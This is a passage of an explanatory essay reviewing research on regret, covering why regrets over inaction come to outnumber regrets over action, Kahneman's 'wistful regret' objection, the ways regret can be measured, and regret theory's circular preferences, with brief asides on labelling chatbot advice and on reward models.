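All of these percentages count people and don't measure how intense their regrets are. According to Towers and colleagues, a 1999 study by the psychologists Julie Feldman, John Miyamoto and Elizabeth Loftus found that inaction regrets were more frequent than action regrets but no more intense. Bonnefon and Zhang also found no reliable difference in intensity, for either recent or old regrets.

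Towers and colleagues asked people to rate the intensity of their greatest regret from 1 to 9. Regrets over actions averaged 6.3, and regrets over inactions averaged 5.7. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the regret, such as whether it involved family or romance and whether it broke one of the person's own rules. Action regrets also seemed to become more intense relative to inaction regrets as more years passed, which is the opposite of what the temporal pattern predicts. Towers and colleagues put the probability that this effect runs in the unexpected direction at about 90%.

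They conclude that inaction regrets seem to grow and action regrets seem to fade only because regrets were counted instead of measured for intensity. I think that conclusion goes too far, because of the question they asked.

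## What makes the balance shift

Towers and colleagues asked people for their greatest regrets, so they mostly heard about regrets that had lasted. Someone whose worst mistake stopped hurting after five years would have named something else. The study's data therefore can't show whether regret over actions usually fades faster than regret over inactions, as Gilovich and Medvec's explanation of the temporal pattern requires.

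Gilovich and Medvec argued in their 1995 review, *The Experience of Regret*, that regret over actions fades because people deal with it, that regret over inactions persists or even grows, and that people can recall their inactions more easily years later. The abstract of Gilovich's National Science Foundation grant lists the same three things to explain. Any one of them would shift the balance on its own, so a shift doesn't prove that all three are at work. The shift is small in the larger studies, so none of the causes can be very strong unless something else offsets it.

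### Mending mistakes and making the best of them

Actions often leave something specific to put right. Somebody who regrets resigning, for example, can ask for the job back or look for a better one. Richardson and Gilovich report that people change their behaviour more to deal with regretted actions than with regretted inactions. When they can't change anything, they also do more to find a more positive way to think about their actions.

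Apologies are a kind of repair that researchers can count. In *Undoing regret on Dutch Television*, Zeelenberg, van der Pligt and Manstead (1998) studied 63 cases from *I Am Sorry*, a show that gave people a chance to make up for something they regretted in a relationship. People were more likely to apologise for something they had done than for something they had failed to do, and those who apologised for a failure to act had waited longer. Guests on a television show are an unusual group, but both results appeared again in large surveys of a representative sample of Dutch adults.

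These results show what people do about regret, not whether they feel better afterwards. Regret over inactions may last because people wait longer to apologise for them. But people may also only start to regret an inaction years later, in which case the late apology is a result of the temporal pattern and not a cause of it. Inactions can also be hard to date. A son who never visited his father in hospital didn't fail on one particular day, so it is unclear when his delay began.

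When people can't repair a mistake, they may look for something good in it. Psychologists often explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. For example, someone who believes they choose sensibly but has given up the better of two prizes can ease the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't much better.

Gilovich, Medvec and Chen (1995), in *Commission, Omission and Dissonance Reduction*, tested this with a game. Participants picked one of three boxes, knowing that one held a grand prize. The experimenter opened one of the other two, revealed a modest prize, and offered to let them trade their box for the other closed one. Whatever they decided, their box turned out to hold a modest prize. People who had switched then put a higher cash value on their prize than people who had kept their first choice. Switching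 had gained them nothing, so the most natural explanation is that they felt more regret and reduced it by thinking better of what they had won.

The participants valued their prizes soon after the game, so the experiment shows that this kind of work can start early. It doesn't show that the work continues for years, as it would have to do to explain the temporal pattern. If people finished it within minutes, action regrets would hardly outweigh inaction regrets in the first week.

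It is also not obvious why people should make the best of their actions but not of their missed chances. *What We Regret Most . . . and Why* (Roese and Summerville, 2005) describes an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert in which people in a supposed photography class chose one of their own photographs to keep. Those who could not change their minds later were more satisfied with their choice than those who could. That suggests people come to terms with what they can no longer change, which would include many missed chances. The psychologist Shai Davidai's answer, in Quartz's *A new study on the psychology of persistent regrets can teach you*, is that a mistake such as missing a friend's birthday provokes a "hot" emotion like guilt, which people find hard to leave unresolved. A missed chance rarely does, so they feel less pressure to deal with it.

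### Old fears and imagined gains

People usually have reasons for not acting, and one of the most common is fear of failing. The woman in the job example might stay because she doubts she could do the new job. If that doubt seems exaggerated ten years later, staying looks harder to justify.

Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec found in *Effect of Temporal Perspective on Subjective Confidence* (1993) that people are more confident of doing well at something when it is far away than when it is close. *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence* reports the same change among students, whose confidence about a midterm exam fell between the first day of class and exam day, three and a half weeks later. But students who had to imagine better outcomes a month before the exam were no more confident than students on exam day. Distance in time seems to raise confidence by changing what people think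 about.

Nervousness also plays a part, because it can lower confidence even when a person's ability is the same. Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998), in *What, Me Worry?*, suspected that people take the jitters of getting ready for a task as a sign that they will do badly. In two experiments, participants who were encouraged to blame the jitters on a neutral source, "subliminal noise", were more confident than those who had nothing else to blame. Somebody looking back on an old decision no longer has the jitters, and may find it hard to see why the decision was difficult.

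Those experiments all involved tasks that people still had ahead of them. Summerville studied hindsight in *The rush of regret*, following 233 women at an American university after they learned the result of applying to join a sorority. On average, they rated their past control over the result at 4.2 out of 7 on the first survey and 4.9 three months later. But when she asked about control over one specific incident that each woman regretted, the average went from 4.3 to just under 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. She suggests that hindsight makes people overestimate their control over broad outcomes with many causes, such as a career, more than their control over particular events.

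Even if old reasons come to look weak, the effect on regret may be modest. Towers and colleagues asked people how justified their decision had been at the time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with 0.16 points less regret on a nine-point scale, so going from "completely justified" to "not justified" would add about 0.6 points.

Regret over inactions may also grow because of what people imagine they missed. If a person acts, the bad consequences are known, and the obvious alternative is not having acted. Someone who never asked a woman out can imagine a wonderful marriage to her, and he will never see evidence that he is wrong.

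Feiler and Müller-Trede (2022), in *The One That Got Away*, found a statistical reason why people overestimate forgone options. Suppose a recruiter interviews ten candidates whose true ability averages 50, and half of the variation in interview scores comes from ability and half from luck. The best candidate scores 72 and the runner-up 64. Luck probably helped both, so the best guess at each one's ability is halfway back to the average, at 61 and 57. The recruiter hires the first candidate and learns on the job that this person's ability is 61, but never learns that the runner-up's is 57. The recruiter therefore compares 61 with the remembered score of 64 and regrets a decision that was right.

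The first experiment, with 800 adults, imitated a dating app. Participants looked at nine blurred photographs, shortlisted two and chose one, which they then saw clearly. Some also saw the runner-up clearly. According to Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*, people who never saw the runner-up clearly felt more regret. They also guessed that it was more attractive than the people who did see it clearly judged it to be.

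In the next experiment, 599 people played a recruiter choosing from ten candidates, and again those who never learned the runner-up's true ability felt more regret. Another 150 people estimated that ability. Their estimates were too high on average, and people with higher estimates felt more regret. In the last and most informative experiment, some of the 197 participants received the best statistical estimate of the runner-up's ability, based on the hiring information, and they felt less regret than the rest. This is good evidence that overestimating the runner-up causes regret.

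But overestimating the forgone option can explain the temporal pattern only if people do it more after an inaction than after an action. Everyone in these experiments made an active choice, so the data can't show whether they do. It is plausible in the job example, because a woman who leaves knows the job she gave up well, while a woman who stays has never tried the one she turned down. The overestimate would also have to last or grow. Müller-Trede (2022), in *When hiring, don't regret the one that got away*, points out that people generally learn less about the options they turned down than about the one they chose, and that imbalance could last for years.

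The statistical argument also depends on having many options. With only two equally promising candidates, the runner-up is the one with the lower score, which is more likely to be too low than too high. A woman choosing between her job and one offer wouldn't overestimate the offer for this reason, unless she had picked it out of many advertisements. If people romanticise the option they rejected even when there were only two, they must have some other reason.

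### Unfinished business

The SorryWatch blog post *Did you forget you stuck me with the bill for your twelve espressos* describes how some psychologists in a Berlin restaurant in the 1920s noticed that the waiters remembered every order perfectly until the customers paid, then forgot it. One of the psychologists, Bluma Zeigarnik, tested the idea in experiments that she published in 1927. According to the encyclopaedia article *Zeigarnik effect*, the usual explanation is that starting a task creates a tension that keeps it easy to remember, and finishing the task releases the tension.

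In *Remembering and Regretting* (1997), Savitsky, Medvec and Gilovich treat a regretted action as finished and a missed chance as more like something unfinished. As Summerville summarises their findings, regretted actions fade from memory more than regretted inactions do. Neal Roese makes a similar point in Kellogg Insight's *The biggest regret of all*: "Lost opportunities linger in our memory longer."

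Memory can shift the balance even if no regret becomes stronger or weaker, because people can't name an action they have forgotten when a survey asks what they regret. Comparing two studies gives a rough check on how much memory matters. The French survey let people name whatever regret came to mind, while visitors to the Chicago museum had to name one action and one inaction. If memory were the main cause, the shift should be much larger in the French survey, but the two shifts were almost the same size. The check is weak because the studies differed in many other ways, and because a museum visitor might forget her worst action and write down a milder one. Still, it suggests that forgetting explains only part of the shift.

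### Regrets that arrive late

Following the same regrets over time is the most direct way to test whether regret over actions fades faster. Summerville did this with the sorority applicants. Within three days of the final decisions, each woman described something about the recruitment process that might have gone better and rated how much she regretted it. She rated it again after a week, a month, two months and three months. Average regret fell from 3.1 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale.

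Two coders could classify 191 of the regrets as actions or inactions, and about 40% were actions. Gilovich and Medvec's account predicts that regret over actions should start higher and fall faster. Summerville detected no difference in either the starting level or the speed of the fall.

Summerville suggests another way for the balance to shift. Suppose a student leaves university with ten regrets over actions and ten over inactions, and half of each fade in the next ten years. The student also comes to regret five more inactions that weren't a bother at the time, such as never learning a language or never travelling. Regrets over inactions now outnumber regrets over actions by ten to five, although none of the original regrets has grown. Summerville argues that this happens because people forget what held them back, such as a lack of money or pressure from their parents, so more and more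 of the things they didn't do seem possible, while they can't add to the list of things they did.

Summerville's explanation would explain why researchers find a shift when they ask people to look back, but not when they follow particular regrets forward. However, people also come to regret actions many years later, such as taking up smoking or buying a house that lost its value. The explanation works only if late regrets are mostly about inactions, which her data don't test.

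Her study also has limits as a test of Gilovich and Medvec. Three months is short, and 50 of the 233 women never returned after the first survey. Each follow-up showed the woman her own description of the event, so she had no chance to forget it. The study therefore gives some evidence on whether people come to terms with their actions faster, but none on whether they forget them faster.

### Open doors and closed doors

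Other researchers think the most important factor is whether a person can still do something about the regret. Roese and Summerville argue that "opportunity breeds regret". If nothing can be done, people explain the regret away, as the photography students did when they couldn't swap their pictures. If something can still be done, the regret lasts because it is useful in pushing people to act.

Roese and Summerville combined 11 data sets covering 3,041 people and found that education accounted for 32% of regrets, ahead of careers (22%) and romance (15%). They think education comes first because Americans can go back to school at almost any age. The ranking could have many other explanations, so they also asked 121 students to think of one regret from the area of life where they had the most opportunity and one from the area where they had the least. Regret averaged 4.7 out of 9 in the high-opportunity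 areas and 4.2 in the low-opportunity ones. The difference is small, and students also rated the high-opportunity areas as more important (7.3 against 6.0), though opportunity still predicted regret after Roese and Summerville controlled for importance.

Roese and Summerville then tried to change how much opportunity students saw in an area of life. In two experiments, students read that psychologists had found either a lot of opportunity in that area or very little. In a third, students listed either many or few examples of it. None of the three experiments reliably changed how much students regretted past events in that area. Roese and Summerville conclude that opportunity affects regret when the outcome arrives, not when people recall it. If so, opportunity can explain which regrets last but not why an old regret would grow.

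Beike, Markman and Karadogan proposed nearly the opposite in *What We Regret Most Are Lost Opportunities* (2009). They argued that regret is strongest when people could once have prevented an outcome but can no longer fix it.

Summerville, who co-wrote the earlier paper, thinks the two sides mean different things by opportunity. Roese and Summerville meant the chance to reach a goal in the same area of life, such as dating again after a break-up. Beike and her colleagues meant the chance to undo a particular situation, such as by getting back together with your ex.

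Her sorority study measured both. Women who thought they could still correct the incident they regretted started with less regret about it, as Beike and her colleagues would predict. Women who thought they could still get what they had wanted from a sorority, such as a better social life, also started with less regret about the result, but their regret faded more slowly. Regret fell by an average of 0.005 points a day, and each extra point on the scale of how reachable those goals seemed slowed the fall by 0.004 points a day. Summerville concludes that people at first regret what they can't fix, and over time keep regretting what relates to goals they can still reach.

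The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The women who could still reach their goals began with low regret, and even the average was only 2.9 out of 7. These women's regret had less room to fall, so it would probably have seemed to last longer whatever the cause.

The two views differ most in what they predict many years later. Suppose the woman turned down a job offer and has since retired. Beike and her colleagues would expect strong regret, because the chance cannot come back. Roese and Summerville would expect her to have accepted it. They cite a study of Berliners by Carsten Wrosch and Jutta Heckhausen, in which older people's regrets were seldom about their own actions and more often about what others had done. If regret over one's own decisions does soften with age, that would count against the temporal pattern, since most of the missed chances that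 are supposed to dominate regret in later life come from a person's own decisions.

### The person one hoped to be

Davidai and Gilovich argue that the difference between actions and inactions only partly explains which regrets last. *The ideal road not taken* (2018) reports six studies in which people's most enduring regrets came more often from falling short of the person they wanted to be than from neglecting their duties. This is partly because people are quicker to take steps about a neglected duty. A woman who forgets her mother's birthday will probably ring the next day, but if she has always meant to write a novel, there is no particular day on which she has to start.

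This could explain the temporal pattern. If unmet hopes are mostly inactions and breaches of duty are mostly actions, regrets over inaction will accumulate over a lifetime even if inaction itself does not make regret last longer. Regrets over duties neglected through inaction, such as never visiting a sick father, could distinguish the two explanations. Davidai and Gilovich's account suggests that people deal with these regrets quickly, while the older account suggests that they linger.

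In the Dutch apology data, people apologised less often, and later, for failures to act than for things they did. Most of the things people apologise for to a friend or relative are presumably breaches of duty, whether they did something hurtful or failed to do something they owed. Inaction therefore seems to delay repair even when a duty is involved.

Some evidence also suggests that regrets over neglected duties last. Towers and colleagues asked people to think of their personal rules, giving examples such as putting the family's needs first, and then to say whether their greatest regret involved breaking one. For 57% it did, and those regrets were more intense than the others, even many years later. This isn't a clean test, because a personal rule can express a hope as well as a duty. But it makes it unlikely that people simply resolve their regrets over broken obligations and are left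 with regrets over unfulfilled dreams.

### What the later judge has learned

It matters to the chatbot company whether a person answering a later follow-up knows more about how the decision turned out, or only remembers it and feels about it differently. If the woman has learned that the new employer went bankrupt, her answer contains information about the advice that nobody had on the first day. If she has only stopped being nervous, or has started to daydream about the job she turned down, her answer can change just as much without adding any such information.

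Some causes are hard to classify. Suppose the woman left her job, regretted it, and talked her way back into it with a pay rise. She now knows more about the outcome, and truthfully says that things went well. But they went well because she repaired the damage, so a label based on her answer would wrongly credit the advice. Lost opportunities are also hard to classify, because she may know for certain that the offer will never come again and still know nothing about what accepting it would have been like.

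| Cause | What is different at the later follow-up | New knowledge or changed feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and apology | The outcome is better because the person mended it | New knowledge, but about a repaired outcome |
| Silver linings | The person thinks better of the same outcome | Changed feeling |
| Old fears look small | The nervousness that made acting seem risky has gone | Changed feeling |
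| Imagined gains | The forgone option seems better than it was, and the person still hasn't seen it | Changed feeling; seeing the option would be new knowledge |
| Unfinished business | Missed chances come to mind more easily than old mistakes | Changed memory |
| Regrets that arrive late | The person has found out what a missed chance was worth, or has forgotten why they missed it | Either |
| Open or lost opportunities | The person knows whether the chance still exists | New knowledge about present options, not about the forgone outcome |
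| Unmet hopes and neglected duties | The person has dealt with more of the neglected duties than of the unmet hopes | Mostly changed feeling |

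## Whether long-lasting regret over inaction is painful or wistful

In surveys, adults name slightly more inactions than actions among their old regrets. Gilovich and Medvec concluded that missed chances cause more suffering in the long run. But Kahneman argued in 1995 that long-term regret over inaction is mostly wistful, a gentle sadness about what might have been, and doesn't trouble people very much.

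### Kahneman's objection

The argument has four steps:

1. When people look back, they mostly name things they failed to do. Kahneman accepted this.
2. The regret in stories like that of the two investors is a "hot" feeling. George wants to kick himself.
3. People who think about old missed chances seldom want to kick themselves.
4. A regret can come top of someone's list without causing much distress, so the number of people who name it doesn't measure how much it hurts.

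If all four are true, actions could cause more pain than inactions at every age, and time would change only which regrets people mention. Gilovich and Medvec's counts would still be correct, but their interpretation would be wrong.

Later data support the fourth step. The New Zealanders who wrote to Towers and colleagues described the greatest regret of their lives, and some felt it only mildly. Their ratings of its intensity ranged from 1 ("I don't regret it much") to 9 ("I regret it immensely"), with an average of 6.0.

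The third step is harder to establish. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman recalls claiming that old people's regret is "wistful, almost pleasant". He jokes that people gain 15 IQ points when a result threatens their theory, because they suddenly think of new explanations, and he counts his own claim about regret as an example. An explanation devised after the result can still be true, but it needs new evidence.

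In the lecture he also says the original finding showed that old people spend much more time regretting what they didn't do. But Gilovich and Medvec asked adults about their biggest regrets, and someone can have a very big regret and seldom think about it.

### The joint studies

Kahneman disliked published critiques, and his opponents were friends, so he suggested that they settle their disagreement by doing research together, an approach he later named adversarial collaboration. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reports three studies of the emotions that accompany each kind of regret.

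Kedia and Hilton (2011) describe and repeat two of the designs in *Hot as hell! The self-conscious nature of action regrets*. In one, participants thought of their biggest action regret and their biggest inaction regret, from either the past week or their whole lives, and rated how strongly they felt various emotions about each. The hot emotions were guilt, shame, embarrassment, anger, disgust, frustration and irritation, and the wistful ones included nostalgia and sentimentality. In the other, participants recalled one regret of each kind and compared the two on each emotion.

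Gilovich and colleagues found that regretted actions mainly brought up hot emotions, while regretted inactions brought up both wistful feelings, such as nostalgia, and despair, such as misery. Kahneman, Gilovich and Medvec agreed that some inaction regrets are wistful, as Kahneman had argued, and others are troublesome, as Gilovich and Medvec had argued. In his lecture, Kahneman sums up the outcome as "everyone was wrong" and says that delayed regret is mostly wistful but can be intense.

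The word "mostly" is stronger than the joint conclusion supports. "Some" and "others" would be accurate whether one inaction regret in ten were miserable or nine in ten were. The joint conclusion also doesn't specify which missed chances lead to despair. Never having learned the violin is presumably easier to live with than never having had children, but the difference might depend more on the person than on what they missed. Average ratings of emotions also can't rule out that the same missed chance feels sweet one day and unbearable another.

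There is also a problem with "hot" as a category. Kedia and Hilton point out that the joint paper combined the hot emotions into one score and gave no figures for each. They therefore ran the first design three times, with 452 people in France and Germany, most of them students, and reported every emotion separately. The average ratings of 149 students in Toulouse, on a seven-point scale, were:

| Emotion | Over an action | Over an inaction |
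|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Shame | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Embarrassment | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Remorse | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Disgust | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Anger | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Irritation | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Frustration | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Regret | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Only emotions in which people judge themselves badly, such as guilt and shame, were consistently stronger for actions. In Toulouse, anger and irritation hardly differed between actions and inactions, and frustration was stronger for inactions, as it was in three of Kedia and Hilton's four studies. This counts against Kahneman's third step, because frustration is neither mild nor pleasant.

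In the German study, Kedia and Hilton separated anger at oneself, which is closer to what Kahneman meant by kicking oneself, from anger at others. Students were angrier at themselves over actions than over inactions, but their anger over inactions was still considerable (an average of 4.45 out of 7, against 5.05 for actions). This is still a weak test of a claim about old people, because a 21-year-old student has had little time to become wistful about a regret. The figures also combine regrets from the past week with regrets from a whole life.

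The last row of the table may matter most to anyone who plans to ask people about regret. The students gave actions and inactions almost the same rating for regret, although the accompanying emotions differed. Kedia and Hilton also found that ratings of regret over an action rose and fell with those of guilt, remorse, shame and embarrassment, while ratings of regret over an inaction rose and fell with those of anger, frustration, irritation and disgust. Two students who both answer "5" may therefore be describing rather different feelings. Kedia and Hilton quote the joint paper's reference to distinct emotions that "confusingly share the same name in the vernacular".

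### Four measures of regret

The two sides were also measuring different things. A researcher who wants to know which of two regrets is worse can ask at least four questions:

- Which one does the person name first? The answer depends partly on memory, and on what the person thinks a respectable life regret looks like.
- Which one troubles the person more? This forces a choice, but it can't show whether either regret troubles them much.
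- How intense is the feeling? People usually answer with a rating, which may describe the feeling at its worst or on an ordinary day.
- How often does it come to mind? The thoughts that matter most here are probably the unwanted ones. Summerville, interviewed in Hidden Brain's *Regrets, I Have A Few*, describes rumination as thoughts that spring to mind unbidden and that people chew over without getting anything new out of them. Many people have a regret without ruminating on it.

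Small differences in wording can change what a question measures. The cards at the Chicago museum asked visitors which they regretted more, but Richardson and Gilovich report the answers as what "troubled" people more. A visitor with a large but wistful regret might have chosen it when asked what they regretted more, but not if asked what troubled them more.

Here is an invented example in which the measures disagree. Ten years ago, the woman in the job example decided to stay. She regrets that, and she also regrets an angry email she sent a colleague that year, which ended their friendship.

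| Question (invented answers) | Staying in the job | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| What is your biggest regret from that time? | She names this | She doesn't mention it |
| Which of the two troubles you more? | | She chooses this |
| How intense is the feeling when you think of it, from 0 to 10? | 2 | 8 |
| How often do you think of it? | Once a week | Twice a year |

A survey that counts named regrets would put her down under inaction, and one that compares intensity would put her down under action.

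One way to combine the measures is to multiply how often she thinks of each regret by its intensity. Over a year, staying scores 52 × 2 = 104 and the email scores 2 × 8 = 16. By this measure, the mild regret does more total harm than the sharp one, so Kahneman can't dismiss long-term regrets merely because they are mild.

But the calculation assumes that an 8 is four times as bad as a 2, which a rating scale may not support. It also counts every wistful thought as a small amount of suffering. If she half enjoys imagining the other job on her way to work, the 104 doesn't measure harm. Kahneman's objection therefore depends much more on wistful regret being "almost pleasant" than on its being "not emotionally intense".

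The chatbot company couldn't tell these cases apart by asking her "Do you regret staying?", because she would say yes whether she daydreamed about the other job or it kept her awake at night.

### What people report when asked about intensity and unwanted thoughts

Few researchers have put all four questions to the same people, but several have done more than count regrets. In their last study, Kedia and Hilton asked 77 students in Toulouse to recall one regret over an action and one over an inaction, and to say which was more painful. The action was more painful for 43% of them and the inaction for 34%, while the rest said both or neither. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. When asked about frustration instead, 47% chose the inaction and 16% the action.

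The New Zealand survey is more useful on what happens over decades. Towers and colleagues found almost no relationship between the intensity of a regret and the years since the event (a correlation of 0.01). If regrets generally mellowed into wistfulness, the older ones should have been weaker. But the survey asked people about their greatest regrets, so it missed many that had mellowed. It also asked how often people thought about the regret and how strongly it prompted 15 other emotions. Those answers would bear directly on Kahneman's claim, but the researchers left them for later reports.

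*Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* (Ranellucci, 2025) provides newer data. Students wrote down their most severe academic regret, such as choosing the wrong course or not working hard enough, and said whether it was about something they had done or not done. They then answered two sets of questions on five-point scales. One measured intensity, meaning how strongly they had felt negative emotions such as embarrassment about the regret in the past few months. The other measured intrusive thoughts, with statements such as "I had trouble falling asleep because I couldn't stop thinking about the regret".

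Ranellucci analysed answers from students in an introductory computer science course, 138 in the first study and 118 in the second. In the first study, regrets over inactions brought fewer intrusive thoughts than regrets over actions (1.72 against 2.04), but the difference in intensity was not statistically significant. In the second, regrets over inactions were less intense (2.39 against 2.82), but the difference in intrusive thoughts was not statistically significant.

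Regrets over inactions scored lower in all four comparisons across the two studies. This suggests a small difference that doesn't always show up in samples of this size, which may be why the studies seem to contradict each other when taken separately. Each student described only one regret, so the comparison is between different people, and those who name an inaction may be calmer in general. The students were also young, averaging about 27 years old in the first study and 20 in the second.

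Students with more intense regrets also tended to have more intrusive thoughts. The correlation was about 0.6 in both studies, so each measure accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. Plenty of students must have felt strongly about a regret that seldom intruded on their thoughts, or mildly about one that often did.

Ranellucci removed "sentimental" and "nostalgic" from the intensity scale because students' answers on those two emotions were almost unrelated to their answers on the rest. This supports Kahneman's view in the 1995 dispute that wistfulness is a separate feeling, not a weak form of distress. It also means that a purely wistful regret gets a low score on this scale, however much it matters to the person. Regrets over inaction may have scored lower because the students minded them less, or because the students felt a wistfulness that the scale no longer measured.

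Regrets over actions can also become less intense. *Regrets Associated with Providing Healthcare* describes interviews with hospital doctors and nurses, most of whose regrets were about something they had done. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the intensity of their regret at an average of 7 for the time of the event and 3 for the day of the interview. The comparison is rough, because the first average is based on 52 ratings and the second on only 25, and people may exaggerate how much regret they used to feel. Ratings for the day of the interview ranged from 0 to 10, so at least one person described a regret that no longer hurt, and at least one gave the highest possible rating. Kahneman's warning that naming a regret is different from suffering from it therefore applies to actions too, and a count of old regrets could overstate the pain of both kinds.

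## Regret theory in economics

People can also anticipate regret and try to avoid it when they choose. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the decision theorist David Bell separately turned this idea into a formal theory. They wanted to explain why people often break the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. In that theory, a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. In regret theory, the value of an outcome also depends on what the person would have got from the rejected option, which expected utility theory leaves out.

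### The formula

The theory represents a choice as a table. Each column is a state of the world, or one way things could turn out, and has a probability. Each row shows what one option gives in each state. The person picks a row without knowing which state will occur.

Take a single state. Let a be the value of what option A gives there, considered on its own, and b the value of what option B gives. Someone who chose A ends up with

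a + R(a − b).

R adjusts for how the two outcomes compare. For someone who chose A, R is negative if A did worse than B, and it represents regret. If A did better, R is zero or positive and represents the pleasure of having chosen well, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. Someone who chose B ends up with b + R(b − a).

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives A's advantage in that state. It depends only on the difference between a and b, so it can be written as Q(a − b), where

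Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

Swapping the two options changes the sign, so Q(−x) = −Q(x). The person then multiplies the advantage in each state by that state's probability, adds up the results, and chooses A over B if

p₁Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂Q(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0.

Regret doesn't always change people's choices. Suppose a person feels no rejoicing, and regret always lowers their utility by half the shortfall. Then Q(x) = 1.5x, and multiplying every difference by 1.5 leaves every choice the same as under expected utility theory. Regret changes choices between two options only if Q is curved.

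Loomes and Sugden assumed that Q bends upward, so that doubling a difference more than doubles its weight. The idea is that large regrets hurt out of proportion to their size. People would then rather risk missing out on 1 point in each of two states than on 2 points in a single state, if all the states are equally likely.

This assumption lets the theory explain puzzling behaviour, such as the same person buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose that value is proportional to money, and that a ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000. In one state out of a thousand the buyer is 999 better off than if she hadn't bought it, and in the others she is 1 worse off. The differences are the same if she pays 1 to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. In both cases she compares 0.001 × Q(999) with 0.999 × Q(1), and if Q bends upward the first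 is larger, so she buys both. Expected utility theory has difficulty explaining this, because somebody cautious enough to want insurance at that price should turn down the ticket.

### A beats B, B beats C, C beats A

An upward bend also has a stranger consequence. Here are three options and three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
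| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three options give a one-third chance each of getting 1, 2 or 3 points. Suppose that Q(1) = 1 and Q(2) = 4, which are the values for a person who feels no rejoicing, doesn't mind missing out on 1 point, and loses 2 points to regret when she misses out on 2.

Compared with B, A is 1 point behind in states 1 and 2, and 2 points ahead in state 3. The sum is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so she chooses A. Between B and C, the differences are −1, +2 and −1, so she chooses B by the same margin. Between C and A, they are +2, −1 and −1, so she chooses C. Her preferences are therefore circular. In each pair, she rejects the option that could leave her 2 points behind.

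The circle depends on how Q bends. If Q is a straight line, all three choices are ties. If Q bends downward, say with Q(2) = 1.5, each sum is negative and the circle reverses, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

No method that scores the options one at a time can reproduce such a circle. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which would make A's score higher than itself. A reward model scores answers in this way. Suppose 70% of raters pick the winner in each pair. The log-odds are about 0.85, so the model would have to score A 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C and C 0.85 above A. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A model that read both options together and predicted the choice directly would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't give each answer its own score.

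A traditional objection to circular preferences in economics is the money pump. Someone who has A and prefers C would pay a penny to swap, then another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A, and end up where she started but three pence poorer. Loomes and Sugden answered this objection in 1987, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, by extending the theory to choices among more than two options. They showed that a person who follows the extended theory doesn't get caught in a never-ending cycle, even if her preferences between pairs are circular.

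### The search for cycles

The early experiments supported the theory. Researchers already knew that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. That looks like a cycle in their preferences, but it could also come from the way experimenters asked for the prices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed an experiment that ruled out this and other explanations, and still found systematic cycles of the kind regret theory allows.

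One of their tasks appears as an example in Loewenfeld (2024), *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*. People chose between pairs of three bets: a sure 4, a 60% chance of 8, and a 30% chance of 18. If Q bends upward, someone can prefer the 60% bet to the 30% bet, the 30% bet to the sure 4, and the sure 4 to the 60% bet. The theory rules out the opposite cycle. This helps in interpreting the results, because careless people might be expected to cycle in either direction.

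Other experiments tested the idea behind the formula more directly, by changing which outcomes occur together while leaving each bet's odds alone. Suppose one bet has a 45% chance of paying 11 and another has a 55% chance of paying 7. In one version, exactly one of the two bets pays each time. In another, both bets pay 45% of the time, only the second pays 10% of the time, and neither pays the remaining 45%. According to regret theory, people should like the second bet better in the second version, because the most they can miss out on by choosing it falls from 11 to 4. Several experiments found shifts of this kind.

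But the second version also shows the 7 in two columns instead of one, and people may give it more weight just because they see it twice. Starmer and Sugden called this an event-splitting effect and tested it separately from the effect of how outcomes line up. *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) concluded that the earlier findings were "largely due to" event-splitting. The remaining effect was in the direction regret theory predicts, but could have been due to chance. Humphrey's *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995) reached the same conclusion with a further experiment.

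In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden repeated the original experiments, found the same lopsided pattern of cycles, and showed that event-splitting didn't cause it. A harder objection to answer is that people who find three bets about equally attractive choose partly at random, and random choices sometimes form a cycle. Later researchers argued that such noise explains the results.

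Loewenfeld describes a 2015 test in which Aurélien Baillon and colleagues measured how strongly each participant responded to differences between outcomes. Most people's Q seemed to bend upward. The researchers then gave each person choices designed to make that person's preferences form a cycle. Simulations suggested that the experiment was almost certain to detect systematic cycles if the theory was right, but it found none. One possible reason is that the measurement was faulty. Each question depended on earlier answers, so participants who noticed could gain by overstating how much they wanted, which would make their Q look more curved than it was.

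In the same year, Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker argued for the theory's historical importance in their review *Regret Theory: A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives*. Their claim is easy to accept, since the theory made regret a topic in economics, but people's choices may still not follow its formula.

### One choice instead of three

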